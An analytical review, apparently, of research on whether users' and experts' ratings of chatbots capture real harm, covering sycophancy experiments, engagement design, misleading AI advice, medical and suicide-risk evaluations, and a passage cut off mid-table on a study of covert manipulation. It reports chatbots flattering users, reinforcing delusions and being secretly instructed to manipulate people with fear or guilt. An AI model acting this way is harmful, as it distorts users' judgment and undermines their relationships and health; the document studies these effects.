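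Average reports were no more accurate, falling within 5 percent of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. They were too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers can't correct the errors by assuming that everyone exaggerates. People's memories are sometimes more accurate. Mosleh and colleagues cite a study in which people who said they tweeted once a day actually tweeted 1.23 times a day on average, although people in the same study substantially overestimated how often they shared things on Facebook.

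Questionnaires about problematic use, including excessive use, correlated even more weakly with the logs, at 0.25. This is only limited evidence against the questionnaires, because a person can use a phone for hours without trouble or have problems from half an hour's use at the wrong times. But a high score is poor evidence of heavy use.

A chatbot panel that relies on remembered hours would therefore often misclassify heavy and light users. Random errors would tend to hide a real link between use and harm, but the errors could create a false link if unhappy people overestimated their use more than others did.

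### Laboratory effects in the field

The widest comparison covers psychology experiments in general. *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?* (Jarrett, 2012) describes 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results, which Gregory Mitchell of the University of Virginia collected from 82 meta-analyses. The correlation between laboratory and field results was 0.71 overall, 0.89 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and only 0.53 in social psychology.

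Research on flattery and quarrels belongs mostly to social psychology, so 0.53 is probably the more relevant figure. A single chatbot experiment may well predict real use less well, because Mitchell compared averages that other researchers had taken over several studies.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do great results in the lab hold up in the field*, the field result was in the opposite direction from the laboratory result in 30 of the 217 comparisons. Most of these reversals came from social psychology, which supplied 80 of the comparisons, so at least one in five of its laboratory effects changed sign in the field. Some of the reversed effects were probably close to zero, so a little noise could change their sign. Mitchell concluded that many small laboratory effects would turn out to be unreliable.

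*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, a book chapter on economics experiments, defends laboratory work by arguing that most such studies only need to get the direction of an effect right. That seems fair for an experiment testing whether flattery can make people less willing to apologise. But in the reversals the direction itself was wrong, so the defence is weakest where effects are small.

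### Does a chatbot rating meet the conditions?

Together, these studies suggest six conditions under which people's answers predict their behaviour fairly well. A typical chatbot rating meets some of them.

| Condition | Does a typical chatbot rating meet it? |
|---|---|
| The choice is familiar | Partly. Most adults have had to decide whether to apologise, but few have had to judge what months of chatbot use are doing to them |
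| The raters resemble the people whose behaviour matters | Often, if users rate their own chats. Usually not, if paid workers read a stranger's |
| The format makes people compare options | Yes for pairwise choices, no for a single score out of 7 |
| There is little social pressure | Partly. Online surveys are fairly private, but "I would apologise" still sounds better than "I wouldn't" |
| The behaviour follows soon | Yes for an apology that week, no for dependence that builds up over months |
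| The person controls the outcome | Yes for apologising, no for making peace, and hardly at all for a false belief they don't know they have |

Familiarity with a choice helps stated preferences match behaviour, but only up to a point. The Swiss researchers analysed only people who said they had voted in citizenship referendums, so their respondents had made this kind of choice before. Sheeran and Webb report that experience at first makes intentions more stable, and therefore a better guide to behaviour. Once repetition turns the behaviour into a habit, intentions matter less. Opening a chatbot app may already be a habit for many users, in which case their stated plans to use it less are weak evidence of what they will do.

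Webb and Sheeran found that changing intentions had about the same effect on behaviour in students as in other people, so students are probably no worse than anyone else at predicting themselves. The university sample in Switzerland did badly, probably because the study used it to predict how other people had voted, whereas Webb and Sheeran's experiments measured the intentions and behaviour of the same people. A live chat about someone's own quarrel therefore has a real advantage over a transcript that a stranger reads.

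The Swiss results favour letting respondents compare options without forcing them to choose one, although survey designers often recommend forced trade-offs. A pairwise vote also compares only two chatbots, whereas the woman who quarrelled with her sister might be choosing between a chatbot and a friend.

Social pressure can distort answers even when nobody is watching. Sheeran and Webb cite evidence that intentions based on people's own beliefs predict behaviour better than intentions based on what others expect of them. Answers to a questionnaire about making up after a quarrel probably reflect both kinds of intention.

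Conner and Norman report that changes in intentions had larger effects on behaviour when the follow-up lasted 11.5 weeks or less. An apology within three weeks falls well within that period.

Control is probably the condition that chatbot ratings fail most seriously. A person can apologise to her sister on her own, but making peace also depends on the sister. Many usage harms, such as losing a skill or coming to believe something false, aren't things people decide to do at all. According to the National Cancer Institute, intentions predict behaviour less well even when success just takes several steps. For cancer screening, they explain about 16 percent of the variation, compared with the usual 20 to 30 percent. Ratings are likely to be best at predicting things a person can do alone and soon.

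### When behaviour is the worse guide

So far, survey answers have been judged by how well they match behaviour. That makes sense for votes and shared headlines, but less so when the question is whether something is good for a person, because people often do things they would rather not do.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Websites can make the same mistake when they treat time spent on the site as a measure of what users want.

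Their model describes somebody scrolling through posts or videos. The person has two selves. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen, while the other thinks ahead and cares whether the visit is worth the time. A visit then goes as follows:

1. The reflective self enjoys items worth v each on average, and gives up W per item by not doing something else. After each item, it stays interested with probability q.
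2. Once the reflective self has had enough, it would like to leave. But each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and whenever that happens the person carries on.
3. These extra items bring the reflective self no benefit and still cost W each.

On average, the first phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items and the second p/(1 − p). Therefore

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

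If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't visit at all.

Suppose v is 2.5 and W is 1, and a company tries out two changes to its site. The numbers are invented.

| Version | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes double the length of a visit, but one doubles the benefit and the other cuts it by two thirds. The company can't tell them apart by visit length alone. If it keeps making the site harder to leave, visits grow to 10 items, where the benefit is zero. If visits grow any longer, the person quits altogether, which the company doesn't expect because it has seen only rising use.

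Kleinberg and colleagues accept that something can be hard to put down without being bad. In another of their examples, items that appeal more to the impulsive self are also more valuable to the reflective self. In that case, use and benefit rise together at first, but benefit later falls while use keeps rising.

Their paper is about content feeds, but the argument applies fairly easily to chatbots. A chatbot could lengthen conversations by ending every reply with a tempting question or by giving better answers. Counting messages wouldn't show which had happened, and neither would checking who comes back the next day, as long as the visits were still worthwhile on balance. Asking people whether they were glad they had stayed might reveal the difference.

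The model is not based on data and leaves out some of what matters for chatbots. It assumes that people can accurately judge how much a visit will benefit them, and it omits how past use can change what a person needs later. For example, someone who has stopped phoning friends because the chatbot is easier to talk to has less to go back to. This lowers W, which makes the chatbot look more beneficial in the formula.

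Experiments that take something away can test whether people's choices served them well. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Tromholt and by Allcott and colleagues in which people stayed off social media. The participants didn't seem less happy, and some seemed happier. If heavy use showed how much people were benefiting, staying off should have made them less happy. But someone may reasonably accept a worse mood in return for news or contact with relatives. Researchers have since tried the same approach with ChatGPT.

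Even so, a one-time rating doesn't necessarily express a person's reflective preferences. Someone who gives a score a minute after hearing that they were right may be acting as impulsively as someone eating another potato chip. Waiting weeks gives the impulse time to pass, but Kleinberg and colleagues assume that reflective preferences are the real ones. That assumption is harder to make when the chatbot may have shaped those preferences. After six months of hearing that the quarrel was her sister's fault, the woman might calmly and sincerely say that she is better off without her.

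## Can users or experts see the harm when they rate?

A rating can only reflect harm that the rater notices. Users may not know whether the chatbot is right. Experts are more likely to know, but they usually see only the transcript and lack the user's knowledge of their own life. To find out how much each group misses, researchers need to compare people's impressions with a separate measure, such as an exam grade.

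### Confidence in wrong answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. Everyone could decline to answer, and some had access to advice from a chatbot. The researchers chose details that the chatbot's underlying model nearly always got wrong, so relying on its advice couldn't be a sensible shortcut.

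When no money was at stake, people got 27.5 percent of the questions right without the chatbot and 9.2 percent with it. The chatbot also made people much less willing to admit ignorance. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 36 percent of the questions without it and 6 percent with it. Since people with the chatbot answered more questions but got fewer right, the chatbot's advice must have replaced some correct answers they would have given on their own.

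Only the third experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of its participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no money at stake | 28% | 10% |
| Confidence, no money at stake | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| Correct answers, money at stake | 33% | 17% |
| Confidence, money at stake | 37.7 | 73.5 |

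Without the chatbot, people's average confidence was close to the percentage of questions they got right. With it, they were far more confident and far less accurate. People this sure of an answer would have little reason to give the chatbot a low rating.

Participants were a little more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 and got more answers right, but their confidence barely fell. People making real decisions may therefore rely on a chatbot less than participants with nothing to lose, though a 10-cent incentive is a weak test of that.

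These experiments can't show how often people accept wrong advice in ordinary use, where chatbots are right much more often. People also don't always trust AI too much. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public identified aircraft with advice that was sometimes wrong. They followed wrong advice in 9 percent of trials and rejected correct advice more often. They had a guide to compare the aircraft with, while people in the film experiments had nothing to check the advice against, which may explain much of the difference.

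### Learning less and working more slowly

Failing to learn maths might do lasting harm, unlike a wrong belief about a film. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Some practised maths problems with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a tutor version that had instructions designed to protect learning, and some without AI. They all then took an exam without AI.

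During practice, students using the ordinary chatbot got grades 48 percent higher than students without AI, and students using the tutor version got grades 127 percent higher. On the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot got grades 17 percent lower than students who had practised without AI. Those who had used the tutor version did about as well as students who had practised without AI.

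According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, students who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think it had made them learn less, and students who used the tutor version thought they had done significantly better on the exam. In fact, the first group did worse than students without a chatbot, and the second did about the same. If the school had asked which chatbot was better, the students would probably have chosen the tutor version, correctly, but the school would not have learned that the ordinary chatbot was worse than none.

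Experienced professionals can make similar mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent reduction and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

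The programmers probably tracked their time reasonably well, because the researchers calculated the slowdown from the times the programmers reported for each task. But the programmers couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. A user who rates how much a chatbot helped with a quarrel has the same problem, because they can't observe how the quarrel would have gone without it.

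The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026), the research group that ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took returning programmers 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Tasks took new recruits 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

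Programmers' expectations were also somewhat informative. TFD (2026) re-analysed the newer data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 12 percent on tasks where programmers had expected a substantial saving, compared with 6 percent overall. This is only one blogger's estimate, but it fits the maths experiment, where people's impressions were better for comparing options than for judging the size of an effect.

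People still report very large benefits. In a separate METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

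### Clinicians reading transcripts

Expert ratings should work well for suicide risk, where clinicians have training and can agree on a checklist. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians rated each conversation and agreed fairly well. They were unanimous about 75 percent of the time, and their agreement score was 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.55 in *SAFE-Teen*.

In 63 of 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one had chosen "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm" for the same aspect of the same conversation. This was the most common kind of disagreement. If clinicians with a shared checklist can differ this much, a single expert's rating of a single conversation isn't very reliable, although the average over many conversations may be.

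The researchers also had four language models fill in the checklist. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they used for their main results, had an agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority rating. That's slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another, which isn't surprising, because a majority rating evens out differences between individual raters. The models did less well on the worst cases, matching between 77 and 85 percent of the 106 ratings where the clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm".

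The chatbots' most common serious fault was failing to confirm whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger. Clinicians marked the chatbot as potentially harmful for this reason in 53 percent of the ratings on whether it had clarified the user's risk. They identified information about suicide methods as a fault in fewer than 4 percent of the ratings on whether it kept to appropriate limits. A missing question is much easier to overlook than instructions for suicide, which almost anyone can recognise as dangerous. Users who are glad not to be asked are especially likely to overlook it.

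Other clinicians might agree less, because all six raters worked for Spring Health, the company behind the study, and had practised with the checklist first. More importantly, agreement shows only that people and models can apply the checklist consistently, not that users of a better-rated chatbot are less likely to hurt themselves. The study couldn't test that because its users were simulated.

A reply may also be good for one user and bad for another. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and 30 types of user. Each type combined a psychiatric vulnerability with something the user wanted from the chat. In one of their examples, a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder keeps asking for reassurance about contamination. The chatbot reassures them, they feel better for a while, and the relief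 makes them more likely to ask again. The same reassurance might be good for someone with an ordinary worry about a dirty kitchen.

A rater who doesn't know about the disorder can't tell these cases apart. In this study, two AI judges' scores had a correlation of 0.9, but again there were no real users whose health could confirm them.

### The person behind the text

Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that even a psychiatrist can't reliably read someone's mental state from a transcript. Two people may write much the same thing while one is calm and open to doubt and the other is agitated and certain. Disturbed language is also only weakly linked to danger. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and some whose thoughts seem completely detached from reality are no danger to anyone.

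This opinion piece by clinicians and researchers contains no new data on the point. The suicide-risk study offers a small test because its researchers assigned each simulated user a level of risk. When clinicians estimated that level from the transcript alone, they matched it in 72 percent of 208 ratings. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, their estimate was too low. Some of these errors may have occurred because the simulated high-risk users were unconvincing, but real people at high risk can also be unconvincing or hide how they feel.

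Using real conversations wouldn't solve this problem. Researchers have audited some, but a real transcript still doesn't include whatever the user left out.

Morrin and colleagues would measure the person as well as the text. After a short conversation, they would ask:

- how certain the person is of the belief they discussed
- whether they would still consider evidence against it
- how agitated or activated they feel
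- how strongly they want to keep chatting

They would then find out how the person slept that night and behaved afterwards. For rarer and more serious harm, they want clinicians to report suspected cases, consenting patients to donate transcripts, and researchers to link the reports and transcripts to health records, which could show hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

The four questions ask less of the user than an ordinary rating does, although they are also self-reports taken straight after a chat. Someone who is becoming convinced that the neighbours are spying on them probably can't say whether the chatbot has harmed them, but they can say how sure they are about the neighbours. If researchers ask before and after the chat, and compare the change with the change after a different kind of chat, the user doesn't have to recognise any harm.

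A change in certainty isn't always harmful, because people should become more certain when they learn something true. In the film experiments, confidence was informative only because the researchers knew the right answers, and a quarrel rarely has a known right answer. Data on sleep and hospital admissions are easier to interpret, but they take longer to collect, and many things besides chatbots affect both.

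Health records can reveal some of the cases that ratings miss. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes a Danish study that found 38 cases in psychiatric notes in which chatbot use had caused harm, for example by strengthening delusions. The notes include only cases that a clinician heard about and wrote down, so the true number may well be higher.

### Good answers that don't help

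Sometimes a chatbot answers correctly but its user ends up no better off. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden and very severe headache. Participants imagined having the problem, named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home.

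The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the language models behind the chatbots. In another test, a language model played the patient and talked to the chatbot in place of a person.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
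| Real people with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose a course of action about as well as people who had used one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Some of the chatbots' knowledge went unused because users didn't tell them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, but they also suggested wrong ones, and users were poor at telling which were right. Only 34 percent of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, and only 39 percent of those in users' final answers were.

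A transcript-rating study could easily have missed how few users identified a relevant condition. A doctor who checked whether the chatbot had mentioned one would have passed about two thirds of these conversations, but only about a third of the users named one afterward.

In other conversations, a doctor would have seen a danger that the user couldn't. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to get emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room, which sounds sensible to someone who thinks they have a bad headache.

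Simulated users were a poor substitute for real ones. They did better overall, and they didn't reliably struggle with the same scenarios as people. If simulated users did 10 percentage points better at choosing a course of action in one scenario than in another, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better, with a margin of error about as large as that difference. For naming conditions, simulated users' results had no relationship to real people's. Simulated users were also too consistent: in 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten attempts at choosing a course of action were right or all ten were wrong.

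This weakens the case for testing chatbots with simulated patients, including the suicidal ones that the clinicians rated. A simulation may be good enough to check whether a chatbot asks about suicidal thoughts, but it is a much less reliable guide to whether a person would answer honestly or act on the reply.

The medical study is limited because its participants were pretending to be ill. Reiter points out that real patients care more about the answer and often have their own ideas about what is wrong. They might describe their symptoms more carefully, or ignore advice they don't want to hear. The data are also from 2024, and today's models are much stronger. Better medical knowledge alone probably wouldn't close the gap, since the models already named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when they had all the facts. A chatbot that asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation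 might close it.

Reiter also describes a trial in which 100 real patients used a Google medical chatbot a few days before an appointment while physicians watched. The physicians never had to stop a session for safety, but in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error. Experts can apparently catch faults in the text during a conversation, but a trial this small could easily miss a rare danger.

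### Which harms a rater can see

Raters can see most dangerous content, and they can see factual errors if they can check the answer. They can hardly see how a conversation affects the user, because neither users nor experts can tell from one conversation what would have happened otherwise.

Ratings can still correctly indicate whether a chatbot helps or harms people when nobody can see the effect. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 people who had been through a breakup to either a single chatbot session or only a survey. In about 20 minutes, the chatbot helped people identify a painful belief about themselves or the relationship, question it and consider other explanations.

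The experience that people rated higher also helped them more. When asked the same day whether they would recommend the app, people who had used the chatbot gave it an average of 7.92 out of 10, compared with 5.80 for people who had only taken the survey. A week later, distress on a standard questionnaire had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 points in the survey group. The effect size (d) was 0.70 at one week and 0.26 after about a month.

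This was an easy test for the ratings, because the trial compared the chatbot with no conversation. About a third of the participants didn't complete the one-week questionnaire, and if those the chatbot hadn't helped were more likely to drop out, the benefit would look too large. Menzel and colleagues also didn't report whether the people who gave the highest ratings recovered most. The trial therefore supports using ratings to judge whether a chatbot helps or harms people on average, but not to identify who benefits.

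A more specific question did help with that. Straight after the session, the researchers asked people whether they had had a sudden insight. Within each group, those who said yes later improved by about 4 points more than those who said no. This may partly be because people who were already recovering found insights more easily. The question also fails Prentice's criterion, because chatbot users improved more than other people who gave the same answer. The researchers estimated that insight accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect.

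People rated the chatbot highly even though it challenged their beliefs and some found its directness uncomfortable. A much harder test of the ratings would be to compare it with a chatbot that agreed that the breakup was the other person's fault. People might recommend the agreeable chatbot just as warmly but recover no faster than if they had only filled in the survey.

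## Do vignette results hold when people talk to a chatbot about their own lives?

The main evidence that an agreeable chatbot can make people less willing to end a quarrel comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who used both vignettes and live chats. They measured the same two main outcomes in each and recruited similar participants (Americans with an average age of 38). Comparing the results can therefore help show whether an effect on people who imagine a quarrel also appears when the quarrel is their own.

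### Two vignette studies and a live chat

In the vignette studies, 1,605 people each imagined themselves in one of four disputes. They didn't know that forum readers had blamed the person whose place they took. Each participant read one flattering or disapproving reply, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

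Besides flattery, the vignette studies tested whether a reply's tone or supposed author mattered. In study 2a, with 804 people, some replies had a warm, human-like tone and others a neutral, machine-like one. In study 2b, with 801 people, all the replies had a machine-like tone, but the researchers told some participants that another person had written them. Neither the tone nor the supposed author made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

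People who thought a human had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher, with no detectable change in their judgment. In study 2a, flattery raised quality ratings by the same amount but also made people feel about two points more right. Anyone using ratings as a surrogate would therefore need to know why they had gone up.

In study 3's live chats, the 800 participants had to recall a past conflict resembling one of four examples, then discuss it for eight turns. The flattering chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, so it was a fairly realistic stand-in.

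### How much of the effect remained

The table gives the effect of flattery in points on the 7-point scale.

| Outcome | Vignettes (2a) | Vignettes (2b) | Live chat (3) | Live effect as a share of the vignette effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling "in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 | 50 to 66% |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 | 37 to 47% |

Both effects went in the same direction in the live chats as in the vignette studies, but they were much smaller. The effect on feeling right was about 57 percent of the average from the two vignette studies, and the effect on making amends was about 41 percent. The figure for amends is very rough and could be anywhere from about 17 to 65 percent, allowing for chance variation in all three studies.

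Some of the drop in effect size from vignettes to live chats may have little to do with the format. The effect on feeling right differed by 0.52 points between the two vignette studies, which used the same four disputes, and by another 0.52 points between study 2b and the live chats. For making amends, the drop from study 2b to the live chats was nearly twice the gap between the vignette studies, so the evidence for a real difference between formats is somewhat stronger for that measure.

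People's preference for flattery weakened a little less in the live chats. Flattery raised ratings of the reply's quality by 0.64 and 0.90 points in the vignettes and by 0.46 in the live chats. It raised people's willingness to come back to the chatbot by 0.83 and 0.96 in the vignettes and by 0.61 in the live chats.

We can work out roughly where the shrinkage came from because Cheng and colleagues report each difference both in points and as a percentage of the unflattered group's score. Dividing the points by the percentage lets us calculate the approximate average in each group, though rounding could make some of the averages for amends wrong by as much as 0.3.

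| Average score out of 7 | Vignettes (2a) | Vignettes (2b) | Live chat (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling right, after disapproval | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Feeling right, after flattery | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Making amends, after disapproval | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Making amends, after flattery | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

After flattery, people felt about equally right whether the quarrel was imaginary or their own. After disapproval, people who had imagined the quarrel rated themselves below the middle of the scale, while people with a quarrel of their own rated themselves slightly above it. The people with their own quarrels may have defended themselves more, or they may have had less to apologise for.

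The pattern was reversed for willingness to make amends. Willingness was similar after disapproval in all three studies, but flattery reduced it less when the other person was real. One possible reason is that people want to get on with a real sister, for example, whether or not they were right in an argument about money, while a vignette involves no real relationship.

### Why the comparison isn't a clean test

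The formats differed in how the quarrels were selected as well as in whose they were. For the vignettes, the researchers chose quarrels in which forum readers had blamed the person but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had taken the person's side. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average. The vignettes therefore came from the cases where a chatbot most clearly disagreed with human opinion.

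Nobody had judged who was in the wrong in the quarrels people discussed in the live chats. The researchers also asked people to recall situations that were ambiguous, so that their opinions could still change, and fairly low-stakes, to avoid distressing them. Flattery distorts people's judgment less when they behaved reasonably to begin with. The effect could therefore have been smaller in study 3 even if talking about one's own life made no difference.

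Other differences could have made the effect in the live chats larger or smaller. Eight turns of agreement ought to influence someone more than one reply. But participants in the live chats knew the history of the relationship, and some may have already settled the quarrel, leaving them little to make amends for.

The live chats also have no benchmark for whether a participant is in the right. In the vignettes, someone who feels entirely in the right disagrees with a clear majority of forum readers, but in a live chat that person may be correct. A one-point rise in feeling right is probably a mistake for some participants and an improvement for others who had been blaming themselves too much, and the average doesn't show how many are in each group.

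A better-controlled test would use the same quarrels in both formats. Researchers could ask strangers to read the live conversations, imagine themselves in each user's place and answer the same questions that the users answered. Any difference between the strangers' scores and the users' would then depend much more on whose quarrel it was.

Even study 3 measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. The measure closest to behaviour was the message people wrote in the vignette studies. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent of people who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one. This is useful support for the scores, because writing an apology takes more effort than choosing a number. But the recipient was imaginary, so nobody had to face her reaction.

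In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran reviewed, the effect on behaviour was a little over half the effect on intentions. If the same were true here, and the live chats kept 41 percent of the vignette effect, the effect on actual apologies would be about a fifth of the vignette effect. This is a crude calculation, since most of those experiments weren't about quarrels, but it suggests that a vignette could greatly overstate the size of a harm while getting its direction right.

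### One chat that didn't increase blame

Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional study with 1,099 people that seems to point the other way. Their three-week trial had found that users of a flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives, possibly because discussing their conflicts with it gave them a worse opinion of the others involved. The researchers tested this explanation after publishing their plan for the study. After one conversation, people who had used the flattering chatbot didn't blame the other person more than people who had used a neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

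Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee worked on both papers, so this isn't a dispute between rival groups. The study wasn't obviously too small, either. If about half the participants used each chatbot, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect size (d) of 0.17. Judging by the confidence intervals in study 3, its effects were about 0.6 for feeling right and 0.26 for making amends. An effect on blame as large as either would almost certainly have shown up.

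The comparison chatbot is probably the most important difference between the studies. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the unflattering replies disapproved of what the person had done. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without taking a side, and a second step removed any validating language left in its replies. Suppose a woman would rate her part in a quarrel 4.7 out of 7 if she asked no one. Flattery raises this to 5.2, and disapproval lowers it to 4.2. An experiment that compares the two finds a one-point effect, but flattery accounts for only half of it.

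The three-week trial provides some evidence for this explanation. Users of the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not significantly more than users of the neutral one. This explanation would also make the null result less surprising. If flattery caused only half the effect on making amends, its effect would be about 0.13, and a study of 1,099 people would miss an effect that small about 40% of the time.

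Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral comparison because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. If a woman describes her side of a quarrel and the chatbot doesn't object, she may conclude that it agrees with her. A neutral chatbot and a flattering one could then do equal harm, and an experiment comparing them would find no difference. The null result is evidence that explicit flattery produces little more blame than neutral replies do, but it doesn't show that either is harmless.

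The studies also measured different outcomes. A woman can decide that she was right to be upset, and put off apologising, without thinking any worse of her sister. The perspective-taking result is harder to explain away. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and suggested that this might be why users became less willing to make amends. If so, users of the flattering chatbot should have been worse at taking the other person's perspective, especially compared with users of a chatbot that set out several perspectives. The effect Cheng and colleagues found may still be real, but this explanation for it looks weaker.

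The chatbots' instructions may also have affected the results. One team's flattering chatbot endorsed what users had done, while the other team's supported their views and reasoning. Testing flattering, neutral and disapproving chatbots on the same quarrels, with both sets of questions, would show which of these differences matters.

Flattery did have some effects in another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 592 people discussed a personal situation with a flattering or neutral chatbot and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). These effects are small and again concern expectations, but they suggest that a study that asks only about the quarrel could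 miss a larger effect of flattery on whether people want to talk to anyone else about it.

### Enjoying the chat and thinking about the problem

People can also rate the same live chat well on one question and badly on another. The Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem of their own. One chatbot validated what they thought, another challenged it, and a third was a popular model with its default settings.

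People whose chatbot validated them liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as signs of greater cognitive engagement, meaning effort to reason about the problem.

The length of people's replies is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on their opinion of the chatbot. But they may write more because they are thinking harder or because they are arguing back. People's sense that they have learned something is also weak evidence of learning. The maths students, for example, overestimated how much the tutor chatbot had helped them.

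The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and engagement. A study that compared a flattering chatbot with an ordinary one might find almost no difference, because the ordinary one already flatters people. That result would be accurate for a company deciding whether to make its product more agreeable, but misleading for someone asking whether the product was already too agreeable.

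Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbot styles in short chats about a situation of their own. Of these people, 54.6 percent said they would most like to continue with the flattering chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another style to say that their preferred style gave the most useful advice.

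Asking users which chatbot is fairer doesn't solve the problem, because their answers may mostly depend on whether the chatbot agreed with them. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, but they were a self-selected minority. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

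### Manipulative language and its effects

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind asked people to act on what they had discussed, not just state their intentions. The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and each covered public policy, investment or health supplements. About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest chatted for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to steer them towards one option. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

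Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then make a commitment, such as signing a petition or agreeing to see an adviser. They could also give up part of their study payment by donating it to a campaign group, investing it in the strategy they had chosen or spending it on a trial of the supplement. The organisations and products were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards, so they believed they were giving up real money.

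| Compared with reading the cards | Public policy | Investment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
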